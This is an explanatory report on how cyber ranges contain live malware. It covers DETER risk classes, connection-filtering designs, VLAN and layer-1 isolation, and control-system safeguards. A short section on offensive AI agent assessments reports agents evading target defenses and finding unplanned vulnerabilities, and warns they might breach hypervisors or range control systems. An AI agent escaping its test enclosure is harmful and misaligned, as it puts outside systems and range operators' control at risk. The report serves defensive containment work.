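# Containing live malware and offensive AI agents on government cyber ranges

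## What a cyber range is and what containment must prevent

A cyber range is a computer network for testing, training and rehearsal, on which people run attacks against real or emulated systems. *Cyber Ranges*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes ranges that combine physical and virtual equipment with a simulated internet, including the web pages, browsers and email that a customer needs. Trainees can legally attack such a network, and engineers can learn how a product fails before it goes into service.

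A live network is a poor place for this work because testers have to hold back to protect its real users. They can't, for example, release a worm in a working hospital to learn whether the monitoring staff will notice it. An analyst can instead open a suspicious file on a single isolated computer and watch which files it changes and which addresses it tries to contact. This shows what the code does to one computer, but not how far it would spread among a thousand, or whether a ship's navigation would survive the loss of a server. A range offers the size and connections of a live network with much of the freedom of the single analysis machine. It also has far more cables, software and staff than that machine, so there are more ways for something to get out.

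*The National Cyber Range* (Christensen 2015), a briefing by the director of the US military range of that name, compares cyber ranges with the older ranges for physical weapons. Both are used to test weapons, train people and rehearse tactics, but the equipment on a cyber range changes much faster. A computer that acts as an enemy server this week may be part of a friendly air-defense network next week. Reusing computers saves money, but anything the enemy server picked up could still be there.

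### Why some tests need working malware

Live malware is malicious code that can spread or do damage. Many exercises instead use a harmless imitation that leaves similar traces. An imitation reproduces only the behavior its maker already knew about, so it is of little use for finding out what a real sample does to a defense it hasn't been tested against.

Christensen gave several reasons for running a test on a range. Some tests, such as releasing self-propagating malware, which copies itself between machines without human help, could be catastrophic on an operational network. Some advanced tactics, such as movement across the internet, need an isolated copy of a complex network. On a range, staff can also quickly build friendly, hostile and neutral networks at different scales and levels of secrecy, and they can return everything to a baseline and repeat a test under hundreds of varied conditions.

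Christensen noted that offensive operations are destructive and that the tools for them are often classified at a higher level than the rest of a training exercise. These attack tools are software that a government builds or buys to break into or damage systems. A range must keep both the tools and knowledge of how they work from getting out. A tool that escapes can damage the computers it reaches, and an adversary who studies it may be able to copy it or fix the weakness it exploits.

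The operators say they accept very dangerous material. Christensen spoke of exposing equipment to "the most malicious and sophisticated uncharacterized code", meaning code whose behavior nobody has yet worked out. *National Cyber Range*, an official web page of the Test Resource Management Center, says the design permits "the unconstrained use of malware". Neither source gives test results to support its statement. In *Test and Evaluation Resources*, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation asks for more investment in networks that resemble real targets, because tests of "cyberspace effects" (roughly, what attack tools do to their victims) need them. A more realistic range has to contain more of the target's software and connections.

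### The National Cyber Range

The National Cyber Range is the best documented military range, although much about it remains secret. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, developed it between 2009 and 2012. According to Route Fifty's *DARPA builds Cyber Range to test security measures* (2010), seven organizations, including Lockheed Martin and Johns Hopkins University, drew up designs and engineering plans in a first phase of about six months. Defense Daily's *Lockheed Moves Forward On Development Of National Cyber Range* reports that DARPA later gave Lockheed Martin $10.8 million to operate and test a prototype. The range that went into service occupies a Lockheed Martin facility in Orlando, Florida.

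The Johns Hopkins prototype matters because its engineers published part of the design. *A Secure Architecture for the Range-Level Command and Control System* (Rosenstein and Corvese, 2012) describes the software that managed the prototype's equipment and kept its experiments apart. The paper is good evidence of how competent designers met DARPA's requirements, but weaker evidence about the Orlando range, because Lockheed Martin built its own prototype.

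DARPA reported in *National cyber range rapidly emulates complex networks* (2012) that the range ran seven large experiments during a one-year trial. In October 2012 it passed to the Test Resource Management Center, the Pentagon office that oversees test ranges. In 2015 the range could run four events at once and imitate up to 40,000 machines. An event is one scheduled test, exercise or rehearsal, from set-up to clean-up. By May 2017, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017), the range could run eight events at once and imitate about 250,000 machines, and it had completed 140 events since the transfer.

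*Test & Evaluation Lessons Learned at the National Cyber Range* (Tamburello, 2016) lists four "hard problems" that DARPA took on. Two of them, rapid network construction and automation, concern efficiency. The other two concern containment. Multiple Independent Levels of Security (MILS) keeps events at different classification levels separate while they run side by side, and sanitization returns equipment to a known clean state after an event.

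The range has since become the National Cyber Range Complex, with several sites. NAVAIR (2023), the Navy's air systems command, announced a site at Patuxent River, Maryland, for aircraft and their subsystems. It joined sites at Orlando, which trains operational cyber forces, Charleston, which works on ships and submarines, and Eglin, which serves the Air Force. *Joint Mission Environment Test Capability (JMETC)*, HigherGov's commercial summary of the 2026 budget request, lists Charleston and Patuxent River as reaching full operation, and Eglin as reaching initial operation, in fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The sites share a core architecture and tools, so a design flaw at one could well be present at the others.

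Two changes since the early days matter for containment. Michael VanPutte of DARPA told Route Fifty in 2010 that the main purpose was to improve the defensive skills of agencies that run networks, but the mission statement in the Test Resource Management Center's *National Cyber Range Complex* also includes the effectiveness of offensive capabilities. DARPA described a self-contained facility in 2012, but today's sites connect to each other and to outside users over dedicated secure networks, so staff must defend a boundary that extends beyond one building. NAVAIR's *National Cyber Range Complex Patuxent River* mentions both closed-loop test systems and links that extend the range to remote locations.

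### Networking and classification terms

Range engineers separate machines with much the same technology that offices use. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a complete computer, and one physical server can run dozens of them. A hypervisor creates the virtual machines on a server, divides the server's processor and memory among them, and stops each from accessing the others' share. A VLAN, or virtual local area network, is a group of machines that a network switch treats as a separate network, even though other groups share the switch and cables. A firewall is a device or program that passes or blocks traffic according to rules about its source, destination and type. An air gap is the absence of any network connection between two systems. Hypervisors, VLANs and firewalls work only if their code and settings are correct. An air gap has no settings to get wrong, but someone can still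 carry a file across it on a USB stick.

Classification levels add a second set of boundaries. In the United States, information is classified Secret if its disclosure could cause serious damage to national security, and Top Secret if the damage could be exceptionally grave. Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) is intelligence that needs extra protection for its sources and methods. A Top Secret clearance alone does not give access to SCI, and people who have access must work with it in an approved room or building called a Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF). The Defense Intelligence Agency accredited the National Cyber Range for work up to Top Secret with SCI. Eglin Air Force Base's *Test Resource Management Center National Cyber Range Complex Eglin Site* describes separate event rooms inside a SCIF at the Florida site for special access programs, which restrict knowledge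 of a project even further.

### Five routes out of a test

Containment covers all the technical and procedural measures that keep code under test, and its effects, inside the range. Isolation is the part of containment that removes or limits network paths out of a test. Isolation alone is not enough, because a test can do harm outside itself by five routes, and some of them need no network:

1. out to the internet;
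2. across to another test;
3. up into the range's control system;
4. forward in time, into the next event;
5. out with people, media or released results.

The internet route has the most potential victims. If an engineer sets up a test with several hundred office computers and leaves one link open for downloading updates, a worm that tries every address it can generate could reach a computer outside. Within hours it could be running at companies with no connection to the range, and nobody could recall it. A simulated internet removes much of the need for such a link. Connections to partner sites need the same care. Tamburello reports that the range has supported thousands of remote users, and a worm that reached one user's office network would have escaped even if it spread no further.

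Harm can also pass between tests that share a building. A test enclosure is the set of machines and links that staff assign to one event and separate from all others. (The designers of the Johns Hopkins prototype called this a "container", which in their papers does not mean a software container.) For example, a company might be trying out a commercial product in one enclosure while a military unit rehearses with a Top Secret tool in another. If a faulty switch joined the two, the company's sensors could record the tool's traffic, and its engineers could take the recording home. In slides on the Johns Hopkins prototype, Rosenstein and Corvese listed hardware that fails with little or no warning among the threats they had to plan for. Even when no secrets are at stake, stray traffic from one test can ruin the measurements of another.

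The control system consists of the range's own software and machines, which sit above the enclosures and assign, wire, start, stop and wipe the test equipment. Rosenstein and Corvese assumed that every enclosure was already compromised and might send malicious commands to the control system or flood it with requests. For example, malware might take over a test server and find the channel through which the server reports its status. It could then send a malformed report that crashes the program reading it in a way that lets the malware run its own instructions and connect two enclosures. A failure here is worse than a leak between two tests, because an intruder who controls the wiring and wiping can open other routes.

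Malware can also escape by staying on equipment that is reused in a later event, even if no cable ever connects the two events. The Test Resource Management Center says that it cleans equipment after an event and can then reuse it at a different classification level. Suppose malware has copied itself into the firmware of a network card, the small built-in program that runs the card before the operating system starts. Staff erase the disks and find nothing wrong. A month later, the card is used in a test of a missile program, where the malware runs again and alters the results or collects data for whoever next has access to the machine.

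The last route is through what people take out of the range. Something leaves after nearly every event, if only a report. An analyst might copy a recording of network traffic to a disk to draw a chart for the customer, without knowingly breaking any rule. The recording would include the complete attack as it crossed the network, so anyone who opened the file could extract a working copy. Deliberate theft is also possible. Rosenstein and Corvese conceded that staff with enough access could cause a leak, and that checks between enclosures would detect it, but that staff able to alter those checks could also alter the logs. People also leave with what they remember, which wiping tools cannot erase.

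### Assessments of offensive AI agents

An offensive AI agent is an AI model with tools and a goal that involves breaking into computer systems, and it acts over many steps without a human choosing each one. To assess one, evaluators build a network of target machines with known weaknesses, give the agent a computer with standard attack software, and set it a task such as reaching a file on an inner server. The model writes a command, and a surrounding program executes it and returns the output. This repeats until the agent succeeds or runs out of time or budget. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes the stages of such an attack as mapping the network, scanning for weaknesses, exploiting one, gaining higher privileges and moving on to connected machines. Two of the models it compared, alias1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each succeeded at half of the range challenges. *AgentCyberRange*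 (2026) found that the models it tested were still far from reliable over a whole attack, and that results varied a good deal between runs. The same models exploited real web vulnerabilities, altered their attack code to get past defenses on the target machines, and identified vulnerabilities that were not part of the benchmark. The last result matters most for containment, because an agent that finds flaws in the targets that the evaluators did not know about may also find them in the hypervisor, the firewall or the control system. An analyst can in principle list an ordinary worm's methods beforehand, since its author supplied them, but an agent can read an error message and try something else.

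## Judging how dangerous the code is and how much isolation it needs

Staff have to judge how dangerous the code is before they assign equipment to a test, because the level of danger determines whether the test may have any outside connection. Military ranges have published little about how they make this judgment. The most detailed public scheme comes from DETER, an academic testbed that the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Homeland Security began funding in 2003.

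The DETER testbed let researchers and companies run security experiments over the internet, on test machines that had no direct route back out to it. Users ran many kinds of experiment, including attacks that flood a target with traffic, but in the early years their malware experiments mostly used simulated worms, which infected nothing. For real malware, the operators had to disconnect the testbed from the internet and do much of the work themselves. *A Plan for Malware Containment in the DETER Testbed* (Ostrenga, Schwab and Braden, 2007) proposed a way to run "moderately risky" real malware while the testbed stayed online, which required a scale of risk.

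### The DETER risk classes

The scale depends on signatures, which are patterns that antivirus software and intrusion detection systems use to recognize particular pieces of malware.

| Class | Malware in the class | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does not mutate from one generation to the next, and scanners recognize it with current signatures | Full support |
| 2 | Mutates into several forms, but each shows a known signature once decrypted (polymorphic) | Full support |
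| 3A | Mutates, and does not show a known signature in all its forms (metamorphic) | Case by case, with extra restrictions |
| 3B | Infects the BIOS, the firmware that starts a computer, or other permanent memory apart from the disk | Case by case, with extra restrictions |
| 4 | Unknown, including samples newly found in the wild | Complete isolation |

Classes 2 and 3A differ in what the malware changes. Polymorphic malware typically encrypts itself with a new key for each copy, so no two files look alike. It has to decrypt itself to run, and the decrypted code is the same every time. Metamorphic malware rewrites the code itself, so decryption may not reveal anything that a scanner can match to known malware.

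Ostrenga and colleagues numbered the classes to loosely match the four biosafety levels that laboratories use for infectious agents, which run from harmless organisms at level 1 to lethal viruses such as Ebola and Marburg at level 4. The top levels use different criteria. Laboratories put Ebola at level 4 because it kills people, even though virologists know it well, while DETER puts code in class 4 because nobody knows it yet. The classes don't depend on how much damage the code does, so a worm that erases every disk it reaches is in class 1 if it copies itself unchanged and scanners recognize it. Ostrenga and colleagues called the classes tentative and accepted that experts might disagree about a given sample.

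The plan was to support only classes 1 and 2 fully, because most of its safeguards relied on a scanner. Staff would scan each sample on arrival, and an experiment could not go ahead if the scanner did not detect it. They would also scan the control system during the test and the results afterwards. The main reason for stopping at class 2 was that, without a signature, it is very hard to automate the check that a log or traffic recording contains no copy of the malware. Metamorphic code could pass that check in a form the scanner did not recognize, and malware in the BIOS or other firmware would survive a disk wipe. The plan also assumed that staff already knew the malware could not infect the firewall around the test.

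Class 4 needed what Ostrenga and colleagues called a "clean room". Antivirus researchers traditionally worked with malware in a locked room with no outside network connection. They admitted only people they had trained and trusted, and no disk that entered the room could leave. These rules are inconvenient, but they work equally well on code no one can recognize.

Three hypothetical samples show how the scale works. The first is an old worm that emails exact copies of itself and that every scanner recognizes. It belongs in class 1, no matter how many computers it once infected.

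The second program steals banking passwords. It encrypts itself differently in each copy, but scanners recognize the decrypted code, so at first it looks like class 2. An analyst then finds that it also writes a small loader into the BIOS. That puts it in class 3B, because the loader could reinstall the program after staff wipe the disk.

The third is a file that technicians found last week on a hospital server and that no scanner flags. It may be a broken program that does nothing, but it stays in class 4 until someone has analyzed it. If an antivirus company issues a signature for it next month and it turns out to copy itself unchanged, it drops to class 1, even though the file is the same. The class depends on what defenders know about the code at the time, so staff have to check the class again before each test.

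### Limits shared between experimenter and testbed

A clean room protects everyone outside it, but it can leave researchers with little to study. Malware often arrives as a small program that contacts a server, downloads the rest of its code and waits for commands. If it cannot reach the server, it may do nothing worth observing.

In *A Two-Constraint Approach to Risky Cybersecurity Experiment Management* (2008), Wroclawski, Mirkovic and colleagues argued that strict containment was holding research back. A fully contained experiment is hard to set up, observe and control, and they noted that overlooked paths, equipment failures and design mistakes can still defeat the containment. DETER's history gives them some support. According to Ostrenga and colleagues, the testbed had lost isolation only when somebody modified its control software, for example to add a feature.

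Their alternative, the two-tier model, divides the limits between the experimenter, who accepts limits on what the experiment does (T1 constraints), and the operators, who set limits on what the testbed allows (T2 constraints). The testbed has to block everything if nothing limits the experiment, but it can block less if the experimenter can guarantee certain behavior and the two sets of limits together keep everything outside the testbed safe.

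Wroclawski and colleagues illustrated this with a worm. The experimenter writes the worm to delete itself unless it receives a "heartbeat" message from a particular machine every 30 seconds. The operators put that machine inside the testbed and stop its messages from leaving, so any copy of the worm that gets out deletes itself within 30 seconds. A fast worm could still spread a long way in that time, so the experimenter also limits the worm to one message after each heartbeat. A copy outside receives no heartbeats and so can't infect anything else.

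This limits the escape to one generation, but that generation can be large. If 100 copies inside the testbed each sent one message every 30 seconds for ten minutes, they would send 2,000 messages, and each one that reached a vulnerable computer outside could infect it for up to half a minute. The limits can also spoil the experiment. A researcher can still use a worm that waits for heartbeats to study how it picks its next target, but not to time its spread. Wroclawski and colleagues suggested that a researcher timing the spread could restrict the worm to a small range of addresses that don't exist on the public internet.

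The model also requires someone to ensure the experiment keeps to its limits. Wroclawski and colleagues thought the experimenter's own belief that it would was enough only for very low risks, unless the testbed also monitored the experiment. Stronger options were to generate the code with a tool that builds the limit in, have someone else audit it, or run it inside a wrapper that blocks forbidden actions. All three are easier for an experimenter who wrote the worm than for one who found it on a server.

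DETER's staff built part of this. In *Current Developments in DETER Cybersecurity Testbed Technology*, Benzel, Braden and colleagues described a prototype in which users could define six of seven planned experimenter limits, including a promise to use only well-known malware from a library that DETER supplied. The missing limit was a promise to use malware with built-in signatures or self-termination, which the heartbeat example needs. Two of the five planned testbed limits worked: each experiment had its own VLAN on the control network, and outside traffic could pass only through "tunnel" machines. Traffic filtering, inspection of packet contents and recording were still to come.

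*Risky Experiment Support*, the user instructions for DeterLab, as the testbed was by then called, shows how the model worked in practice. Researchers described their experiment and its risks to the staff and asked for permission. On a web form, they stated whether the malware could spread by itself and listed each outside address and port that the experiment had to reach. A firewall on the tunnel machine allowed those connections and logged attempts at any others. It did not log permitted traffic, so the log would not show malware misusing a permitted connection.

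### Deciding connection by connection

A list of permitted addresses is of little use to someone who doesn't yet know which ones the malware will contact. In *Safe and Automated Live Malware Experimentation on Public Testbeds* (2014), Alwabel, Shi and colleagues called the two-tier containment "crude" because it relied so heavily on the researcher's expertise. To let novices run live malware safely, they proposed that software decide what to do with each connection as the malware attempts it.

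In their design, all traffic from the infected machines passes through one computer, the Warden, which handles each attempt in up to four steps:

1. It blocks the connection and observes the malware. If the malware halts, or makes fewer or less varied requests to its operating system than it does with the connection, the connection is necessary.
2. It redirects a necessary connection to an imitation server inside the testbed, which gives a valid but generic reply. A web request, for example, gets a success code and random content.
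3. If the generic reply does not bring out enough of the malware's behavior, the system tries to build a custom imitation of the server.
4. If that fails, it lets the connection out to the internet, watches it, and cuts it off at any sign of harm.

The third step uses symbolic execution, which analyzes a program by treating some of its input as unknown. For example, the malware might continue only if the first byte of the server's reply is 7 greater than the second. The analysis tool follows both bytes through the program as unknowns, records the condition, and passes it to a solver, which finds a reply that meets it. The method fails when the malware scrambles the reply too thoroughly for the solver to work backwards, for instance when it needs a decryption key from its controller.

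The Warden can also change how it handles a connection partway through. A connection to a web server may be a harmless check, a request for instructions or the start of an attack, and the opening packets look the same in each case. The Warden could therefore allow the opening exchange, slow the next few packets and drop the rest.

Alwabel and colleagues ran 600 samples for 20 minutes each, first in isolation and then with the generic imitation servers. Of the 600, 390 (65 percent) tried to reach a remote host. Together, those 390 produced 67,974 flows over TCP and 18,800 over UDP, the two common ways of carrying data across the internet. Most of the traffic was web requests and address lookups. The researchers took this as a sign that malware communicates in a limited number of ways, which imitation servers could be made to handle.

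Their breakdown of the web requests is less encouraging. Of the 2,791 requests they sorted by purpose, 2,513 were attempts to contact the malware's controllers and 236 were downloads of further programs. Only 5 were simple checks for an internet connection, which a generic reply can satisfy. For nearly all the rest, the malware probably needed something specific from the server, and building the custom imitations was still largely manual work.

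Alwabel and colleagues had not tested the safety of the design, because they had not yet built the firewall that would enforce the decisions. They planned to run all outgoing traffic through intrusion detection systems to catch known attacks, but conceded that polymorphic attacks and zero-days (attacks on weaknesses that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) could still get out. They considered this risk minimal because researchers had identified only 18 zero-days between 2008 and 2011. That figure leaves out any that nobody noticed, and it doesn't reflect the risk on a range whose customers bring their own zero-days.

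A simpler version, Fantasm, did go into use on DeterLab. It sorted connections mainly by type (Deng, Shi and Mirkovic, 2017, *Understanding Malware's Network Behaviors using Fantasm*). It let out address lookups and both plain and encrypted web traffic, sent email, file transfers and "ping" messages (which check whether a machine is reachable) to imitation servers, and dropped everything else. It also stopped any sample that made too many connections without getting an answer, which is typical of scanning and of attempts to overload a target.

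Deng and colleagues ran 2,994 samples for five minutes each, with full containment or with this partial connection, and 1,737 of them used the network. Of those, 1,354 (78 percent) produced more network flows with the partial connection. They concluded that 78 percent of such samples go dormant under full containment, but their measurements show only that the samples did less. Some of the increase is also to be expected, since any program that gets an answer goes on to its next request.

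Nobody complained about the traffic in twelve weeks, and the testbed's address appeared on none of 203 published blacklists. This is better evidence than the 2014 proposal had, but it would not reveal one break-in that the victim didn't notice. Deng and colleagues noted that an attack exploiting a software flaw needs only one connection. Fantasm's limit on unanswered connections would not stop such an attack on a web server, because the server would answer.

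### A cluster with no outside connection

Researchers in Montreal and Nancy instead ran their highest-risk experiments on machines with no link of any kind to the outside world, as *Isolated virtualised clusters* (Calvet, Davis and colleagues, 2010) describes. One reason they didn't use DETER was that its security policy at the time ruled out the high-risk experiments they wanted to do.

The main Montreal cluster had 98 identical server blades, each able to run many virtual machines. It was in the inner zone of a guarded laboratory, and a university committee reviewed the risks of each project. A smaller cluster of 14 blades on wheels was used for development and teaching and could have a restricted connection to other networks.

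In their largest experiment, they rebuilt Waledac, a botnet that sent spam. A botnet is a group of infected computers that take orders from a common controller. The copy had 3,000 infected virtual machines, a layer of relay servers, a command server that issued properly formatted orders, and mail servers to receive the spam. It sent 13,200 messages a minute, and none of them left the room.

The researchers then ran a successful Sybil attack on it, adding machines that posed as members of the botnet and redirected the real members to a false command server. They also found that both the real and the false command servers came under severe load, which helped to explain some of Waledac's design choices. They believed that neither a simulation nor observation of the real botnet could have revealed this. Trying the attack first on the real Waledac would almost certainly have shown its owners where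 it was weak.

Isolation slowed the work. When virtual machines failed to start properly, the researchers couldn't access the experiment network directly to find the fault, and they couldn't look anything up online while they worked. Outside collaborators had to travel to the laboratory or work through someone on site, so the Montreal cluster had at most a few dozen users. The simulated network also had a very simple layout, with every machine connected to a central point.

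Calvet and colleagues did not allow unknown malware on their main cluster, even though it was air-gapped, because they were concerned about code that can detect a virtual machine or break out of one. When Alwabel and colleagues ran 19,412 small tests on an emulator, a program that imitates a processor, nearly half gave a different result than on a physical computer. Malware can run the same kind of test to detect an emulator and then hide its malicious behavior. Waledac did check for virtual machines, but only while unpacking itself, so Calvet's team ran a copy they had already unpacked.

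### Realism, risk and unknown code

The Waledac experiment was realistic without an internet connection because the researchers had already analyzed the botnet in detail and could build every server it expected to find. When researchers understand malware this well, there is little reason to let it connect to the internet. A good imitation inside the range produces the same behavior without risk to anyone else, although the analysis needed to build it takes months.

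With unknown code, researchers don't know what to imitate. They would learn the most by letting it connect, but they also have the least basis for predicting what it will send. Fantasm's twelve quiet weeks are weak evidence about a sample that no scanner recognizes, because Deng and colleagues chose only samples that more than half of the antivirus products had labeled malicious. Most of these would probably have been in class 1 or 2 on the DETER scale. A connection also exposes the range, because the malware's owners may notice that someone is studying it or, as Wroclawski and colleagues warned, attack the testbed in return.

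The DETER scale has a related weakness. Because it ranks code by how well scanners recognize it, it says least about the code that matters most. Class 4 contains the harmless broken program from the hospital server along with the best work of a foreign intelligence service. Treating both as lethal is a sensible precaution for a university that rarely sees either. It is much less useful to a military range. The uncharacterized code that the National Cyber Range says it accepts is all in class 4, and so is nearly any government attack tool, since a tool that scanners recognize has lost much of its value. (An AI agent that writes new commands as it goes gives a scanner even less to match.)

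Attack tools differ helpfully from captured malware in that their authors know what they do. The author can limit where a tool spreads, build in a way to stop it, and let an auditor read the code. The two-tier model can use that knowledge, but the signature scale can't. The questions on DETERLab's form about whether the malware spreads by itself and what it needs to reach are also more informative here than whether an antivirus product has seen it before.

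None of these proposals survives in its original form. Ostrenga and colleagues left the programming and a test by friendly attackers for later, and DETER's later papers describe the two-tier model instead. Researchers continued to use Fantasm, including for a study of 999 samples in *Malware Analysis Through High-level Behavior* (2018), but DeterLab has closed. Mirkovic, Kocoloski and Balenson reported in *Enabling Reproducibility through the SPHERE Research Infrastructure* (2024) that DeterLab's users had moved to SPHERE, a successor funded by the National Science Foundation and still under construction.

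SPHERE's designers chose three levels of access. Most experiments can use the web and SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote machines, because researchers need to download software. Riskier work that needs broader internet access gets it, with automated monitoring. The most dangerous experiments run in complete isolation, much as class 4 would have in 2007. The project's public page, *Security and Privacy Heterogeneous Environment for Reproducible Experimentation*, gives no criteria for deciding which experiments need complete isolation.

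## Isolating the range from the internet and each test from the others

Staff can provide the isolation a test needs in three ways. They can use hypervisors, VLANs and firewalls to keep tests apart in software while the tests share the same equipment. They can use a special switch to rewire the equipment so that no path connects one test to another. They can also disconnect the whole range from the outside world. The methods differ mainly in what the separation depends on, and a range can combine them.

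### Separation by software

*Experiment Isolation in a Secure Cluster Testbed* (Lahey, Braden and Sklower) describes how DETER used VLANs to contain an experiment that tries to break out and attack its neighbors. DETER gave experimenters full administrator rights on their machines, so any malware that took over a machine could change its network addresses to those of a machine in another experiment.

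A false address doesn't get a machine's packets out of its VLAN, because the switch goes by the physical port. The switch gives each packet the VLAN number of the port it arrived on and sends it out only through ports with the same number. If ports 1 and 2 belong to VLAN 501, and ports 3 and 5 to VLAN 503, packets from a machine on port 3 can reach only port 5, whatever address the machine uses. Software on the machine can also write a VLAN number into a packet, but DETER's switches dropped any packet whose number didn't match its port.

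This stops a worm that scans for other machines and an experimenter who types the wrong address. Lahey and colleagues thought mistakes were much more likely to cause trouble than misconduct. They considered the separation complete as long as the switch hardware didn't fail and nobody had compromised the server that configured it. Even then, the tests share the switch's capacity, so heavy traffic in one can slow another. DETER's staff added software to warn users when this happened.

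DETER's control network was harder to protect. Every test machine had an extra connection to it, through which the control server started the machine, loaded its disk and monitored it. If experiments shared the control network, malware that found this connection could scan every experiment on the testbed, or insert its own code while the server was loading someone else's machines. An experimenter could also accidentally send attack traffic over the control connection, because operating systems don't clearly distinguish it from the others. DETERLab's user instructions listed another risk, that malware would overwhelm the control network and its servers.

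Lahey and colleagues placed a device called the Tagger between the control servers and the test machines. It gave each experiment its own VLAN on the control network and held a table showing which machine belonged to which experiment. When a packet came from a test machine, the Tagger compared the machine's hardware address with the VLAN number that the switch had added. A machine posing as a member of another experiment would have the wrong number. The control server kept the table up to date and gave the router next to the Tagger a fixed list matching each machine's network address to its hardware address. The list was fixed because the usual method lets machines announce their own addresses, so a hostile machine could answer for its neighbors.

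The Tagger's table must always be correct, though. DETER's software could move a machine between experiments in several ways, and programmers had to add code to each to update the table. If they missed one, a machine could join a new experiment while its control connection stayed in the old one.

DETER's history suggests that mistakes of this kind are a serious danger. Ostrenga and colleagues reported that changes to the control software had caused DETER's only losses of isolation, so they wanted staff to keep that software stable whenever a malware experiment was running. Their account covers the years up to 2007, and they didn't report how often isolation failed or what got through. Most of the worms in that period were simulations that didn't try to escape. The record is a good reason not to change control software during a dangerous test, but it is weak evidence that the isolation would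 hold against hostile code.

DETER's operators hired a team from Sandia, a US national laboratory, to attack the testbed and look for weaknesses. Benzel, Braden and colleagues (2007), in *Design, Deployment, and Use of the DETER Testbed*, reported that the team found several exploitable vulnerabilities, some specific to DETER's configuration and network address translation. The operators changed the configuration immediately. Flaws like these can go unnoticed for years if nothing running on the testbed searches for them.

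DETER's wiring gave packets from an experiment no route to the internet, but the operators also kept firewalls in place in case someone plugged a cable into the wrong port. For live malware, Ostrenga and colleagues planned a much stricter firewall that would pass only a remote-screen session, with screen images going out and keystrokes and mouse movements going in. Its software would inspect both streams, including the images, because malware might send a malformed one to attack the program that reads it.

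Large tests also depend on hypervisors. *National Cyber Range Overview* (Ferguson, Tall and Olsen, 2014) described a range that combined "a multitude of virtual machines" with physical hardware. The hypervisor has to keep the virtual machines on a server apart while handling their constant requests, for example to write to a disk or send a packet. If its code handles a request wrongly, malware may be able to take over the server and every virtual machine on it.

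Attackers have broken out of virtual machines outside the laboratory. In March 2025 Broadcom, which owns VMware, released fixes for three flaws in VMware's hypervisors and said it had information suggesting that attackers had already exploited them. Someone with administrator rights inside a virtual machine could combine the flaws to reach the server beneath. An attacker in an office would first have to gain those rights, but on a range the experimenter often has them from the start, and so does any malware the experimenter runs as administrator. Installing the fixes promptly would not have protected anyone attacked before they were released.

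Malware that escapes its virtual machine can cross into another test hosted on the same server. If the whole server belongs to one test, the escaped malware is still inside that test's enclosure. The Johns Hopkins prototype assigned physical machines to enclosures, so it didn't need a hypervisor to keep tests apart. A range built this way can still use hypervisors to make a test larger.

### Rewiring with a layer-1 switch

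Network engineers divide a network's work into layers. Layer 1 is the cable and the signal in it. Layer 2, where VLANs operate, moves packets between machines on a local network, and layer 3 routes packets between networks. Lahey and colleagues noted that layer 2 is the lowest layer that programs on a test machine can reach.

A layer-1 switch joins two ports much as a cable would, passing the signal along without reading the packets. Ports that it hasn't joined have no path between them. Malware can't get across by forging an address or a VLAN number, because the switch doesn't read either.

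The switch still depends on the control system. If the control software connects a Secret test to an unclassified one, any traffic can pass between them. The switch also does not filter traffic between machines that are meant to be connected, so an enclosure with a link to a partner site needs a firewall on that link, however good its internal wiring is.

Hardware can also fail without warning. Rosenstein and Corvese proposed guarding against malicious or careless vendors by buying only from trusted ones, working with them on ways to test the equipment, and testing new hardware and firmware extensively before using it. Those measures would catch a switch that often fails to disconnect two ports, but would be less likely to catch one that somebody had altered to fail on command.

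### Full disconnection

If the range has no link to the outside, malware can't reach the internet over the network, however sophisticated it is, and nobody has to configure a firewall correctly to stop it. DETER's operators wanted a clean room of this kind for unknown malware. In the version that Benzel and colleagues described, disk drives and memory chips never leave the room.

Isolating the range depends on people following the rules and on there being no forgotten connections. Radios are an obvious worry. The National Cyber Range has an area for classified wireless tests where, according to Christensen, customers could bring phones, tablets and other mobile devices. Unplugging the network cables would not isolate a phone, so staff would also have to shield the room or control the radio signals in some other way.

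A disconnected range is also harder to maintain. Its staff can't download a fix for a hypervisor, so someone has to carry it in on a disk, and every disk is a chance to bring in something else or take something out.

Even on a range disconnected from the internet, staff need VLANs, physical rewiring or separate equipment to isolate tests in the same building from each other, unless they run only one at a time. DETER's operators planned for this exception. They normally shared the testbed among many users, but could reconfigure it for exclusive use by a more dangerous experiment. There would then be no other test for the experiment to leak into, but more than a hundred users could lose access to about 300 machines while it ran.

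### The Johns Hopkins control system

The Johns Hopkins prototype used a layer-1 switch, so its isolation depended on the control system never making the wrong connection. Secure Decisions, a division of the software company Applied Visions, built the control system between January 2010 and April 2011 for the team led by the university's Applied Physics Laboratory. Rosenstein and Corvese, who worked for the company, gave it three functions: managing the range's equipment, managing many experiments at once, and keeping each experiment isolated.

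Requests to the system came from programs that staff used or from the tests. They went first to the Range Controller, which applied the range's operating rules. The Range Controller then passed to the Switch Controller any request that would change the wiring, the power, or which machines belonged to which test.

The Switch Controller had two parts, the Transaction System and the Action Processor. The Transaction System planned each change as an ordered list of steps, which it produced by combining the details of the request with a fixed template for that kind of task, such as creating or destroying an enclosure. The Action Processor carried out the steps one at a time. It was the only part of the system that could change the wiring or power, or move a machine from one test to another.

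The programmers had written the templates, with all the necessary isolation checks, into the code. Staff could request only a whole task, so an operator whose test was running late could not tell the system to join port 12 to port 40 and skip the checks. Each step was independent of the others, so a reviewer could examine the code in small pieces. The system recorded its progress as it went.

Rosenstein and Corvese designed the system so that no part could initiate, plan and execute a change by itself. Malware that took over the Range Controller could request tasks but could not remove the checks from the templates. A fault in the Transaction System might produce a dangerous list of steps, but the Action Processor had to verify the list before carrying it out. The Action Processor could do the most harm because it directly controlled the wiring. The designers gave the most critical parts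 the most isolation and physical security.

They also required the system to keep a correct record of the range at all times, even halfway through a change or after a hardware failure, because the checks rely on that record. A system that wrongly listed a Secret server as free could follow every step of a template and still connect that server to an unclassified test.

A separate controller managed each experiment from inside its enclosure. Malware was more likely to reach this controller than the range's control system, so the designers destroyed the controller along with the enclosure and gave the next enclosure a new one.

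### What a cross-domain guard adds

Each enclosure still had to send some messages to the control system. The designers assumed that malware might be generating them, so they put a cross-domain guard on each enclosure's channel. The guard is a device that lets only specified, checked messages pass between networks with different levels of trust or classification.

An ordinary firewall might pass any status report sent from the right machine to the right port. A guard also checks the contents. For example, it might accept a report only if it consists of a test number and one of the words "building", "running", "destroying" or "failed". If malware sent a report ten thousand characters long, the guard would discard it before it reached the control system.

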